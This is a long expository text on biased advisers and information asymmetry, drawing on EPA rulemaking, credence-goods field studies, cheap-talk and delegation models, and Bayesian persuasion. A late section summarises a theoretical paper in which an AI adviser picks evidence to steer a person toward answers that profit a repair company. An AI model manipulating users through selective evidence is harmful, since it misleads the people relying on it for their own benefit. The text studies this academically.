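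Nobody here has hidden anything or bribed anyone. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry and companies are not trying to manipulate them. Some companies do try, since they can succeed by wearing opponents down without persuading them. An agency can use the same method on its own overseers.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for this imbalance in 90 EPA rules, nearly all of those that limit toxic air pollution from major industrial sources. The EPA issued them between 1994 and 2009. Law students went through the index of each rule's file and recorded who had contacted the agency, when and how. Before the EPA had even published a proposal, it had on average the following contacts for each rule:

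| Who was in contact with the EPA | Average contacts per rule before the proposal |
|---|---|
| Industry, informally (meetings, calls, letters) | 84 |
| Industry, in connection with the EPA's formal requests for information | 86 |
| State regulators | 9 |
| Public interest groups | 0.7 |

Once anyone could comment on the proposals, industry still supplied over 81% of the comments. The students also coded the changes that the EPA said it made in response to significant comments. Rules that drew more industry comments had more changes that weakened them.

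The legal scholar Steven Croley had earlier objected that if one group gives an agency biased information, its opponents will have the opportunity to rebut it. They had that opportunity here, but they were usually absent before the proposal, when the agency was forming its ideas. Press coverage and judicial review didn't make up for their absence. Wagner reports that major newspapers mentioned only about 15% of the 90 standards over twenty years, and her *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed just 8% of them.

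The study is better evidence of unequal access than of capture. The EPA had to base each limit on what the cleanest plants in an industry achieved, so it had good reason to ask the industry. One EPA official told another researcher that without such contact the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous". The EPA did not have to record early contacts, so the counts are incomplete. Wagner and colleagues also assumed that every change that weakened a rule came from industry, and they counted a new paperwork deadline the same as a higher emissions limit. They discuss whether the EPA might start with an unusually strict proposal because it expects pressure to weaken it, in which case some of the weakening would not harm the public.

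Still, the findings raise a problem for the theory that procedures keep agencies in line. When Congress reformed the Clean Air Act in 1977, it required the EPA to keep a more elaborate written record, partly so that affected groups could see what the agency was planning. If Wagner is right, a longer record also makes it harder for the poorer groups to sound the alarm.

Wagner would keep the records open but make people do more to sort what they submit. Appeals courts already limit the length of briefs, and judges exclude evidence that would waste a jury's time. Wagner also proposes that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has argued over the rule, which would give officials a reason to make sure someone on the other side can still follow the argument.

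## Do professional advisers exploit clients who know less?

The EPA can hire engineers to check what a company tells it, but a patient with a toothache has to take the dentist's word that she needs a filling, and she may never find out whether she did. Economists call such services *credence goods*. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, define them as services where the client cannot tell which quality fits her needs, but the seller can find out by making a diagnosis. Often the client cannot tell afterwards either. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed two new parts or one. In an earlier article with the same title, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast credence goods with wine, whose quality the buyer knows once she drinks it.

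A seller of credence goods can do more than the client needs (*overtreatment*), do too little (*undertreatment*), or charge for work he hasn't done (*overcharging*). In the standard theory, if the seller is not liable for the result and the client cannot check what he did, he always supplies the cheapest service and charges for the most expensive. Clients would foresee this and stay away. But people do go to dentists, so the theory must be incomplete.

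### How advisers treat themselves

One way to test an adviser's honesty is to see whether he follows his own advice. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with houses the agents sold for themselves. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

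The agents' pay could explain this. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price gets only about $170 of that for showing the house for another week and a half, so he does better by persuading his client to take an early offer. If she pays a total commission of 6%, or $18,000, the $11,100 she loses is more than half of the commission, though she might still have done worse without an agent.

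Agents may also own nicer houses than the records show, or be more patient sellers. But Levitt and Syverson found larger distortions where agents had a greater information advantage, which nicer houses don't easily explain. Rutherford and colleagues (2005) studied 193,007 sales and found a similar premium of about 4.5%, but no difference in how long the houses took to sell. If that is right, bad advice about early offers cannot be the whole explanation, and agents may work harder on their own sales.

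Financial advisers seem to be a different case. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent advisers trained people posing as clients with different portfolios. Some chased funds that had recently done well, a mistake that benefits advisers. Others held a lot of company stock, or already had cheap, well-diversified index funds, which leave an adviser little to earn. The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a good portfolio. Merely careless advisers would also have made mistakes that went against their own interests. Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012) called the result "cosmically unsurprising", because good advice is simple and leaves little to sell.

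The audit didn't measure what the advice would have cost over time. ideas42, a behavioural research organisation involved in the study, published a brief, *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), which cites other research on this. That research estimates that advisers' conflicts of interest cost $17 billion a year in the United States and lower individuals' returns by about one percentage point. If a saver with $100,000 earned 5% a year instead of 6%, she would have about $265,000 after twenty years instead of $321,000. She might still be better off than if she had left the money in cash.

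However, many advisers may believe what they tell their clients. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. They chased returns and bought expensive funds, even after leaving the industry. This looks more like honest error than exploitation, although firms that depend on fees may prefer to hire people who believe in expensive funds. The distinction matters little to clients, except that bad advice is harder to detect when the adviser believes it.

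### When work runs short

Researchers can also check whether advice changes when the adviser needs money. The economists Gruber and Owings (1996) studied American obstetricians between 1970 and 1982, when the birth rate was falling. Fewer births meant less income, and a caesarean paid more than a normal delivery. Gruber and Owings found that a 10% fall in fertility was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in a woman's chance of having a caesarean. A falling birth rate doesn't itself make a woman more likely to need surgery, so the economists attributed the rise to the doctors' finances.

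The effect is small next to the overall trend. Caesareans rose from roughly 5% to 18% of American births over those years, and a fall in births of about 14% would account for less than one percentage point of that rise. Some women may also have asked for the operation. Later, from 1989 to 1996, fertility fell by 10.1%, but the caesarean rate also fell, by 13.3%. One explanation is that the growth of managed care, in which insurers control treatment and payment more closely, had removed doctors' financial reason to prefer surgery.

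Direct evidence on fees is also weaker than it first appeared. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had fewer caesareans than privately insured patients. *Physician fees and procedure intensity* (Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin, 1999) estimated that between half and three-quarters of this gap arose because the extra fee doctors received for a caesarean over a vaginal birth was smaller under Medicaid. A replication, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, found that other trends over the same period accounted for much of this relationship, and concluded that paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raises the rate by about one percentage point. None of these studies can show which operations were unnecessary.

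In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent the same man, with the same X-ray, to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had a small patch of decay that had not gone through the enamel. Swiss guidelines and four dentists who helped with the study advised against filling it, so the researchers could judge each recommendation. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, while a standard check-up cost about 84. Across all the visits, the dentists recommended an average of about 150 francs of unnecessary work per check-up, though a patient can refuse it.

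Some of this was probably error. The dentists proposed fillings in 13 different teeth, and a dentist who only wanted money could have picked the tooth that had something wrong with it. But the dentists who recommended fillings also had more free time, offering an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists who overdiagnosed the patient were about 21 percentage points more likely to recommend a filling, but allowing for this hardly changed the link with waiting times. Worse dentists may still have fewer patients, which could explain the link. Still, the patient's teeth were the same at every visit, so the differences in advice had to come from the dentists.

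### What makes advice more honest

Clients get better treatment when they seem to know more. In an experiment in Athens that Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, researchers took 348 taxi rides in sets of three, with each set following the same route at nearly the same time. In each set, one passenger posed as a local, one as a Greek from elsewhere and one as a foreigner. Drivers took both outsiders on longer detours than the local. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greeks on 6%, typically by about €3. Honest mistakes would not depend on the passenger's accent, but some drivers may have cheated foreigners for being foreign rather than for not knowing the fares.

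Knowledge helps patients most when it applies to everyone with the same complaint. In Chinese hospitals where doctors earned money from prescriptions, people trained to pose as patients with flu-like symptoms received antibiotics on 64% of visits. When they showed that they knew antibiotics were often inappropriate, the figure fell to 39%. The Zurich patient needed to know about the condition of his own tooth, which is harder to look up than general medical advice.

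On half of his visits, the patient told the dentist that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions, and was waiting for a reply. This made no significant difference. Of the dentists he told, 27% recommended a filling, compared with 29% of the others. The website's dentists could contradict the diagnosis but were not competing to do the work. In a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues, second opinions did reduce overtreatment, so getting a second opinion may matter more than the threat of one.

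Taking away the adviser's profit works better in the studies that tested it. In another Chinese experiment, the economist Fangwen Lu told some doctors that the patient would buy the drugs from them and others that he would buy them elsewhere. She also varied whether the patient had insurance. Doctors who expected a share of the money wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while those who expected nothing treated both alike. In Japan, doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe respond to the profit on each drug, but doctors who only prescribe do not. Separating diagnosis from treatment is harder in surgery, because a surgeon who only diagnosed would have to send every patient to somebody else for the operation.

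*Liability*, the duty to provide a good enough service, also works well in the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues ran a market with 936 participants in which sellers knew what each buyer needed and buyers did not. They compared liability with *verifiability*, which lets the buyer see what she received, so the seller cannot charge for something else.

| Rule | Possible trades that took place | Share of the possible gains that people achieved |
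|---|---|---|
| Liability | 82% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% |
| Neither | 45% | 18% |

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability, because sellers would set prices that gave them the same profit on either service and then have no reason to cheat. Kerschbamer and Sutter think it failed partly because some sellers are envious or spiteful and will mistreat a buyer even when they gain nothing by it, which liability gives them less opportunity to do.

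But liability only prevents undertreatment. A taxi driver who must take his passenger to the right address can still take a longer route than necessary. Liability also requires someone to check whether the service worked, and a court would struggle to find out whether a patient still has a headache.

### Telling the client about the conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that clients can end up worse off when advisers disclose their conflicts of interest, even though disclosure is meant to help clients discount biased advice. People guessed the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly, with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The second group suggested higher values, and went higher still when the guessers knew how the advisers were paid.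 Guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. On average, disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more.

An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may exaggerate because he expects the client to discount what he says, or because he feels that exaggerating is fair once the client has been warned. In later experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private.

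Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't always backfire. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no effect in either direction. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers turn down the conflict, and many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Outside the laboratory, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest*, sent patients information about their doctors' payments from industry. The patients learned about the payments, but their trust in the doctors and their attendance at appointments barely changed. Disclosure therefore seems more useful for persuading advisers to give up conflicts than for helping clients work out how much to discount the advice.

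### Conscience and reputation

Norms restrain advisers more than the basic theory predicts. On 77% of rides, Athenian taxi drivers did not overcharge foreigners, although the drivers would almost certainly never see these passengers again. Nearly three-quarters of the Zurich dentists recommended no filling. In a laboratory experiment with 128 people, fewer than a quarter behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings. When 96 car mechanics played sellers in the credence-goods market, they responded to the rules much as students did, though at first they were more inclined to overtreat.

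These norms vary among advisers, and they weaken when the client has less reason to care. Only 39% of the Zurich practices displayed their price level as the law required, and those that did were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. In Austria, Kerschbamer, Sutter and colleagues took computers with a simple, obvious fault to 61 repair shops. The average bill rose from €70 to €129 when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay. Most of the difference came from charges for extra working time. The shops did unnecessary repairs only for customers who mentioned insurance.

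Reputation seems to protect clients less, because customers can punish only what they notice, and with credence goods they often notice little. In an American experiment by the economist Henry Schneider, a driver took a car with several planted defects to garages 91 times. On some visits he said he was looking for a regular mechanic, and on others he had moving boxes in the back and said he was leaving town. Mechanics recommended unnecessary repairs on about 30% of visits and missed at least one defect on about 80%. A garage loses paid work when it misses a defect, so many of these misses must have been due to carelessness. The driver was charged a lower diagnosis fee when he posed as a potential regular, $37.70 instead of $59.75, but the recommended repairs were no better. However, Rasch and Waibel, who studied 134 German garages, found more overcharging close to motorway exits, where more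 customers are passing through.

Competition has the same weakness. Letting buyers choose among sellers in Dulleck and colleagues' market lowered prices and increased trade from 45% to 73%, but undertreatment also rose, from 53% to 73%, and the total benefit hardly changed. In a statement to Congress about the audit of financial advisers, Schoar warned that honest advisers may lose clients who know little about finance to rivals who make exaggerated claims.

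Norms probably work best when the profession agrees on the right answer, as it did about the Zurich patient's tooth. An obstetrician deciding whether a slow labour has gone on too long has much more room for judgement, and her income can influence the decision without her breaking any rule or even noticing.

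## What can a biased adviser convey, and when is it better to let it decide?

An adviser who expects his client to discount what he says can exaggerate more to compensate, as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment may have done. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a biased adviser can still convey through *cheap talk*, which is advice that takes no money or effort to give, that nobody can verify and that binds nobody. If the adviser instead commits in advance to producing particular evidence, the client can rely on more than his word.

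### Why only rough advice is believable

Suppose a mayor has to decide how high to build a flood wall. The right height, θ, is between 0 and 1 metre, and she considers every height in that range equally likely. Her engineer knows θ, but he always wants the wall 10 centimetres higher, perhaps because he would be blamed for a flood and doesn't pay for the concrete. His bias, *b*, is 0.1. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the wall's actual height and the height they want, so an error of 20 centimetres is four times as bad as an error of 10. The mayor knows all of this except θ.

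Without advice, she builds a wall of half a metre. Her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is as bad as being wrong by 29 centimetres every time.

Now suppose the engineer tells her a precise height and she believes him. If the right height is 0.4, he says 0.5 and gets the wall he wants. If she takes 0.1 off whatever he says, he says 0.6. However she interprets his numbers, he can pick the one that gets him a slightly higher wall. She therefore cannot rely on precise reports, even though she knows exactly how biased he is.

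She can rely on a rough report because any exaggeration would have to be large. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and she takes "low" to mean below 0.3. She builds the wall to the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right height is 0.25, he wants 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "low". If the right height is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two options. When the right height is above 0.3, he says "high". Neither of them can gain by behaving differently.

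The boundary between "low" and "high" has to be at 0.3 metres. If the mayor took "low" to mean anything under half a metre, she would build either 0.25 or 0.75. An engineer who knew that the right height was 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. He would therefore say "high", and the word would no longer mean at least half a metre.

A third category is impossible here. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of such a game the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected an error in the proof without changing the theorem.) In the flood-wall case, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT. With *b* = 0.1, three ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 metres, but there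 is only one metre to divide. In general, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The lower ranges are narrower because the engineer is tempted to exaggerate, which makes a low report more believable.

With two categories, the mayor's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is much lower than 0.083, but her typical error is still about 18 centimetres. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain why credit ratings come in a few coarse grades, according to Blume, Lai and Lim's 2017 survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*.

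The engineer doesn't benefit from his bias. The average wall is still half a metre high, as it would be without him, so he has not moved the mayor's decisions towards his own aims overall and has only made himself less useful to her. His own expected loss is hers plus *b*², or about 0.041, and his loss would fall to 0.01 if he could prove the exact height to her. A principal who knows her adviser's bias and allows for it correctly is therefore hard to capture by talk alone, but she does lose information.

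There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which the engineer's advice is unrelated to θ and the mayor ignores it, since neither gains by being the only one to change. Crawford and Sobel argued that people will probably settle on the most informative equilibrium, which in this example both sides prefer before the engineer learns θ.

More talk hardly helps. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that even a neutral mediator cannot reduce the loss below *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.03 for *b* = 0.1, as long as the mayor remains free to decide. The mediator has to add noise to reach even that limit. In one of the best schemes, he recommends a wall of 0.1 whenever the engineer reports a right height below 0.04, and also, at random, in just under 1% of other cases. Because the recommendation is sometimes random, the mayor builds 0.1 when she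 hears it, instead of the 0.02 she would build if it always meant a height below 0.04. The engineer can accept 0.1, so he admits it when the town needs hardly any wall, which makes a third category possible.

Advice can be more informative when it covers more than one thing. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the buyer takes, as long as she takes one. If he only praised his goods, she would learn nothing. But he has no reason to lie about which of the two is better, so she can believe him on that. Her chance of buying then rises from one half to two-thirds, and both gain. The comparison would stop being credible if he earned a higher commission on one product, as many financial advisers do.

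### Handing over the decision

If the mayor let the engineer decide, he would build every wall 10 centimetres too high, and her loss would be *b*², or 0.01. That is about a third of her loss when she listens to him and decides for herself, because her walls are then the right height on average but can be off by as much as 35 centimetres.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds more generally. A principal does better to hand over the decision than to keep it and listen to advice, provided the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the flood-wall case, she should hand it over whenever the adviser's bias is below about 0.29. This includes advisers with a bias between 0.25 and 0.29, even though they can't tell her anything useful.

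However, she must be able to commit to leaving the engineer's order unchanged. If he orders a wall of 0.5, she can infer that the right height is 0.4 and will want to change the order. If he expects that, he will order 0.6, and they are back to cheap talk. Aghion and Tirole's shop owner didn't have this difficulty, because she could not infer from the manager's favourite site which other site she would have preferred. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), a principal deals with one agent after another and can keep her promise for the sake of future dealings. When the bias is small, she typically does best to accept the agents' choices up to some threshold.

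Dessein found that a principal who delegates a decision is usually worse off if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is presumably because an agent who fears a veto adjusts his proposals to what will pass, so she learns less from them. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this finding. In its model, a veto is better at any level of conflict if it makes the agent drop poor projects he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough.

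A mayor is captured if she keeps the formal right to decide but always honours her promise not to use it. If the engineer's bias grows by 10 centimetres, every wall will be built 10 centimetres higher. She is still better off than if she had resisted. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, the same thing happens without any promise. One division of a firm honestly tells another its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other takes the advice at face value. The informed division gets its way whichever division has formal authority.

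### Setting a ceiling

The mayor can do better still by letting the engineer choose any height up to a limit. The best limit is 1 − *b*, or 0.9 metres. The economist Bengt Holmström first posed the problem of which decisions a principal should permit, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved it for cases like this one.

When the right height is below 0.8, the limit makes no difference, and the wall is 10 centimetres too high as before. When it is between 0.8 and 1, the engineer builds to 0.9. The average right height in those cases is also 0.9, so the mayor would build the same wall if she knew only that the right height was in that range. Her expected loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087. A lower limit would too often stop him from building as high as she needed. She doesn't need a minimum height, because he never wants to build too low.

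The following table gives her expected loss at different levels of bias, assuming the most informative talk possible.

| Engineer's bias | She ignores him | She listens and decides | He decides | He decides, up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
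| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The ceiling matters little when the bias is small but a great deal when it is large. At a bias of 0.3, she would do better to ignore the engineer than to let him decide without a limit, but he is still useful to her with a ceiling of 0.7 metres. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling falls to 0.5 metres, which is what she would build without him.

Goltsman and colleagues proved that no binding rule can do better in this setting, even one that sometimes picks the height at random. Under more general assumptions, the best set of permitted decisions can have gaps, but *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that an unbroken range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Such rules are also easy to enforce. The mayor can measure a wall without knowing anything about floods, just as a company can stop an employee from spending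 more than a set amount without knowing what he should buy.

### An adviser who knows less, or whose bias is unknown

Delegation does well in the table partly because the engineer knows the right height exactly. The working paper *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) cites later research in which listening can be better than delegating if the agent is imperfectly informed.

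In the flood wall example, the mayor may get better advice from an engineer who knows less, because he can't exaggerate by just a little. Suppose his instruments show only which quarter of the metre the right height falls in. If it is in the second quarter, his best estimate is 0.375 and he would like 0.475. If he tells the truth, the mayor builds 0.375, which is 0.1 below what he wants. If he claims the third quarter, she builds 0.625, which is 0.15 above it. He therefore tells the truth, as he does in every other quarter, and her expected loss is only about 0.005. That is less than she would lose with a perfectly informed engineer under any arrangement in the table. If she let this engineer decide, her expected loss would be about 0.015, because it would reflect both his ignorance and his bias.

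The case for handing over the decision also depends on her knowing the bias. Suppose she thinks it is 0.1 when it is 0.4. If she lets the engineer decide freely, she loses 0.16, almost twice as much as if she had never hired him. With a ceiling of 0.9, she loses about 0.10. If she listens and decides for herself, he says "high" every time and she loses about 0.11. She would have done better to ignore him in all three cases, but she loses by far the most when he decides freely.

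Knowing the average bias is also not enough, because her loss depends on the square of the bias. An engineer who is equally likely to want every wall 30 centimetres too high or too low has an average bias of zero. If she let him decide without limits, her loss would be 0.09, which is more than if she guessed.

If she was right about the range of heights to expect, she could estimate the bias from his past decisions, because the average wall would exceed half a metre by that amount. But she would need about thirty walls to tell a bias of 10 centimetres from one of 20 with reasonable confidence, and most towns build fewer than that.

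### What people do in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe the adviser's bias or what he knew, so most tests of cheap talk are experiments. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports one in which a sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver overshot it by a set amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 across versions.

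As the theory predicts, senders revealed less the more their interests differed from the receivers', and average earnings were close to the predicted ones. But senders consistently revealed more than the theory allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. When senders wanted the receiver to overshoot by 4, the messages should have carried no information, but after the message "5" the true number was 1 in 44% of cases and 9 in only 5%. It averaged 3.25, compared with 5 if the message had been uninformative.

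This behavior persisted over 31 rounds. Giving senders only imperfect information about the number made no noticeable difference, which suggests that receivers weren't simply deferring to an expert.

Cai and Wang think people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Some senders always tell the truth, and some receivers always believe what they are told. Slightly more strategic senders name the number they would like the receiver to choose, and slightly more strategic receivers subtract the expected exaggeration. About three-quarters of the players fitted one of these patterns or a more elaborate one. A trusting receiver loses when she meets an exaggerating sender but does well with an honest one, which helps explain why average earnings stayed close to the theory's predictions while individual behaviour did not. Some senders may also dislike lying.

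The finding has held up in later work. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese players of a related game. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) review 25 years of experiments and conclude that people do communicate less as their interests diverge. But they find little or no support for the theory's main prediction about how, which is that senders reveal only which of a few broad categories the truth falls into. Senders tend instead to exaggerate by some amount.

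In most of these games the receiver knew how far the sender's interests differed from her own. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders advised a receiver who did not know what either of them wanted. The senders still revealed more than predicted at first, but they exaggerated more and more as the game went on, and communication broke down.

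## How far can control of the evidence move a rational person?

An engineer who can only talk cannot raise the average height of a flood wall if the mayor correctly allows for his bias. An adviser who controls what evidence the mayor sees can sometimes influence her much more, even if she reasons without error. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed an adviser who commits in advance to a rule for what evidence he will produce and show. The person he advises knows the rule and updates her beliefs correctly.

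Their main example is a prosecutor and a judge. The judge's *prior*, her belief before she sees any evidence, is that there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. She wants the right verdict and thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if her *posterior*, her belief after seeing the evidence, is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he has to report everything he finds.

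If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he establishes the whole truth every time, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

| What the prosecutor does | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
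|---|---|---|
| Investigates nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Establishes the whole truth | 30% | 100% |
| Runs the investigation that suits him best | 60% | 70% |

The prosecutor never lies to the judge, and the judge knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She still convicts twice as many people as are guilty. She is right 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

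A prosecutor who wanted acquittals would investigate nothing, and the judge would convict nobody. The prosecutor can therefore move the conviction rate anywhere from 0% to 60%, which gives him wide control over the judge's decisions. But he cannot push her accuracy below 70%, because her prior implies that she would be right that often if she ignored him and always acquitted.

### The general method

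The prosecutor's power is limited because the judge cannot expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction on average. If she expected that, she would already have changed her belief. Her possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to her prior. In the example, she is certain of innocence 40% of the time and assigns a 50% probability to guilt the other 60%, which averages to her prior of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

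The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% convictions because each one needs a posterior of at least 0.5, and a higher rate would push the average posterior above the prior of 0.3. A judge who convicted only when she was 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants (0.3 / 0.9), and only about three of every 33 people she convicted would be innocent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that some investigation can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, so correct reasoning imposes no other limit. The chance that the investigation must incriminate an innocent defendant equals the posterior chance of innocence after an incriminating result, times the chance of such a result, divided by the prior chance of innocence. This is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three in seven.

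For other problems, they draw a graph of the adviser's payoff against the person's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If he designs evidence that leads her sometimes to one belief and sometimes to another, his payoff on average lies on the straight line between those two points. The most he can get is therefore the height, at her prior, of the smallest *concave* function that is nowhere below his payoff. A function is concave if a straight line between two points on it never passes above it. Here this function rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, and is flat after that. At her prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

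*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces this method, called *concavification*, to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. While advising the American arms control agency in the 1960s, they studied whether American negotiating strategy might give the Russians clues about the US arsenal. The graph is easy to draw only when there are two or three possible states of the world.

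The same technique can serve purposes that most people would approve of. Kamenica describes a model by the economist Edward Lazear in which police want to deter speeding. Suppose 10 officers can each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers obey the limit wherever they think the chance of meeting an officer is at least 20%. If the officers could be anywhere, the chance is 10% and everyone speeds. If they always patrol the same 10 miles, drivers slow down only there. But if the police announce that the officers will be within a particular 50 miles, the chance there is 20% and drivers obey the limit on all 50.

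In both examples, the person chooses between two actions, and small changes in her belief usually don't affect her choice. The prosecutor loses nothing when evidence of innocence lowers the judge's belief from 30% to zero, because she was going to acquit anyway. The mayor, however, raises or lowers her planned wall whenever her estimate changes. If the engineer from the previous section could commit to a rule for disclosing his evidence, his best rule would be to show her everything. Withholding evidence would not raise the wall's average height, and it would make individual walls worse for both of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that as the number of possible actions grows, the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small. Control of evidence is therefore most powerful over yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to convict, approve a drug or operate.

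### How much can she gain from a biased adviser?

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no better off than if she had decided on her prior alone. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much better a person can do when there are many facts to learn, with an AI as the adviser. In the model, the person answers *n* yes-or-no questions and gets a point for each correct answer. The AI knows all the answers but wants her to say yes as often as possible. For example, she might be a homeowner asking which of six repairs her house needs, and the AI might belong to a company that sells repairs.

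Let *R*₀ be the score she can expect from her prior alone. They proved that if the AI chooses its evidence as well as it can for its own purposes, her expected score is at most

(*n* + *R*₀) / 2.

Its evidence raises her score at most halfway from her prior score to a perfect one. She can expect to get at least half the answers right by guessing, so her score is at most 3/2 of her prior score.

The proof uses a simple scheme that is always available to the AI. The AI shows her two complete sets of answers, the true set and a decoy drawn at random from her prior, without telling her which is which. If the answer to a question is yes in either set, she thinks yes is at least 50% likely, so she says yes. The AI's best scheme must get at least as many yeses as this one. But she is wrong whenever she says yes and the true answer is no, so the more yeses the AI gets, the fewer answers she can get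 right.

If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each question as a separate trial and do what the prosecutor did. If the facts are related, evidence about one question also affects her beliefs about others, which can make it harder for the AI to mislead her about all of them at once. Yachbes and Tardos constructed a case with six related questions in which her prior alone gives her 3.1 correct answers and the AI's evidence raises this to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. Nobody yet knows the highest possible ratio, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

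These results set upper bounds on what she can gain, but don't guarantee that she gains anything. The general bound even assumes that if several schemes suit the AI equally well, it uses the one best for her. Her only guarantee is the lower bound set by her prior. The results are also purely mathematical and would apply equally to a human adviser with the same aim, so they don't show how any existing AI system behaves.

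### Can the adviser bind itself?

The prosecutor gains from his investigation only because he must report what it finds. If he could say anything he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit them all. She would still be right 70% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved more generally that an adviser gains at least as much when he can commit to reporting what he finds as under any other form of communication. Their results therefore set an upper limit on how far he can move someone who reasons correctly.

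Some advisers are committed in this way. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors will willingly disclose the evidence against the accused. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling any patients. Schools commit to grading policies, and Kamenica points out that it doesn't matter if a school already knows each student's ability, as long as it has many students and employers know how it grades.

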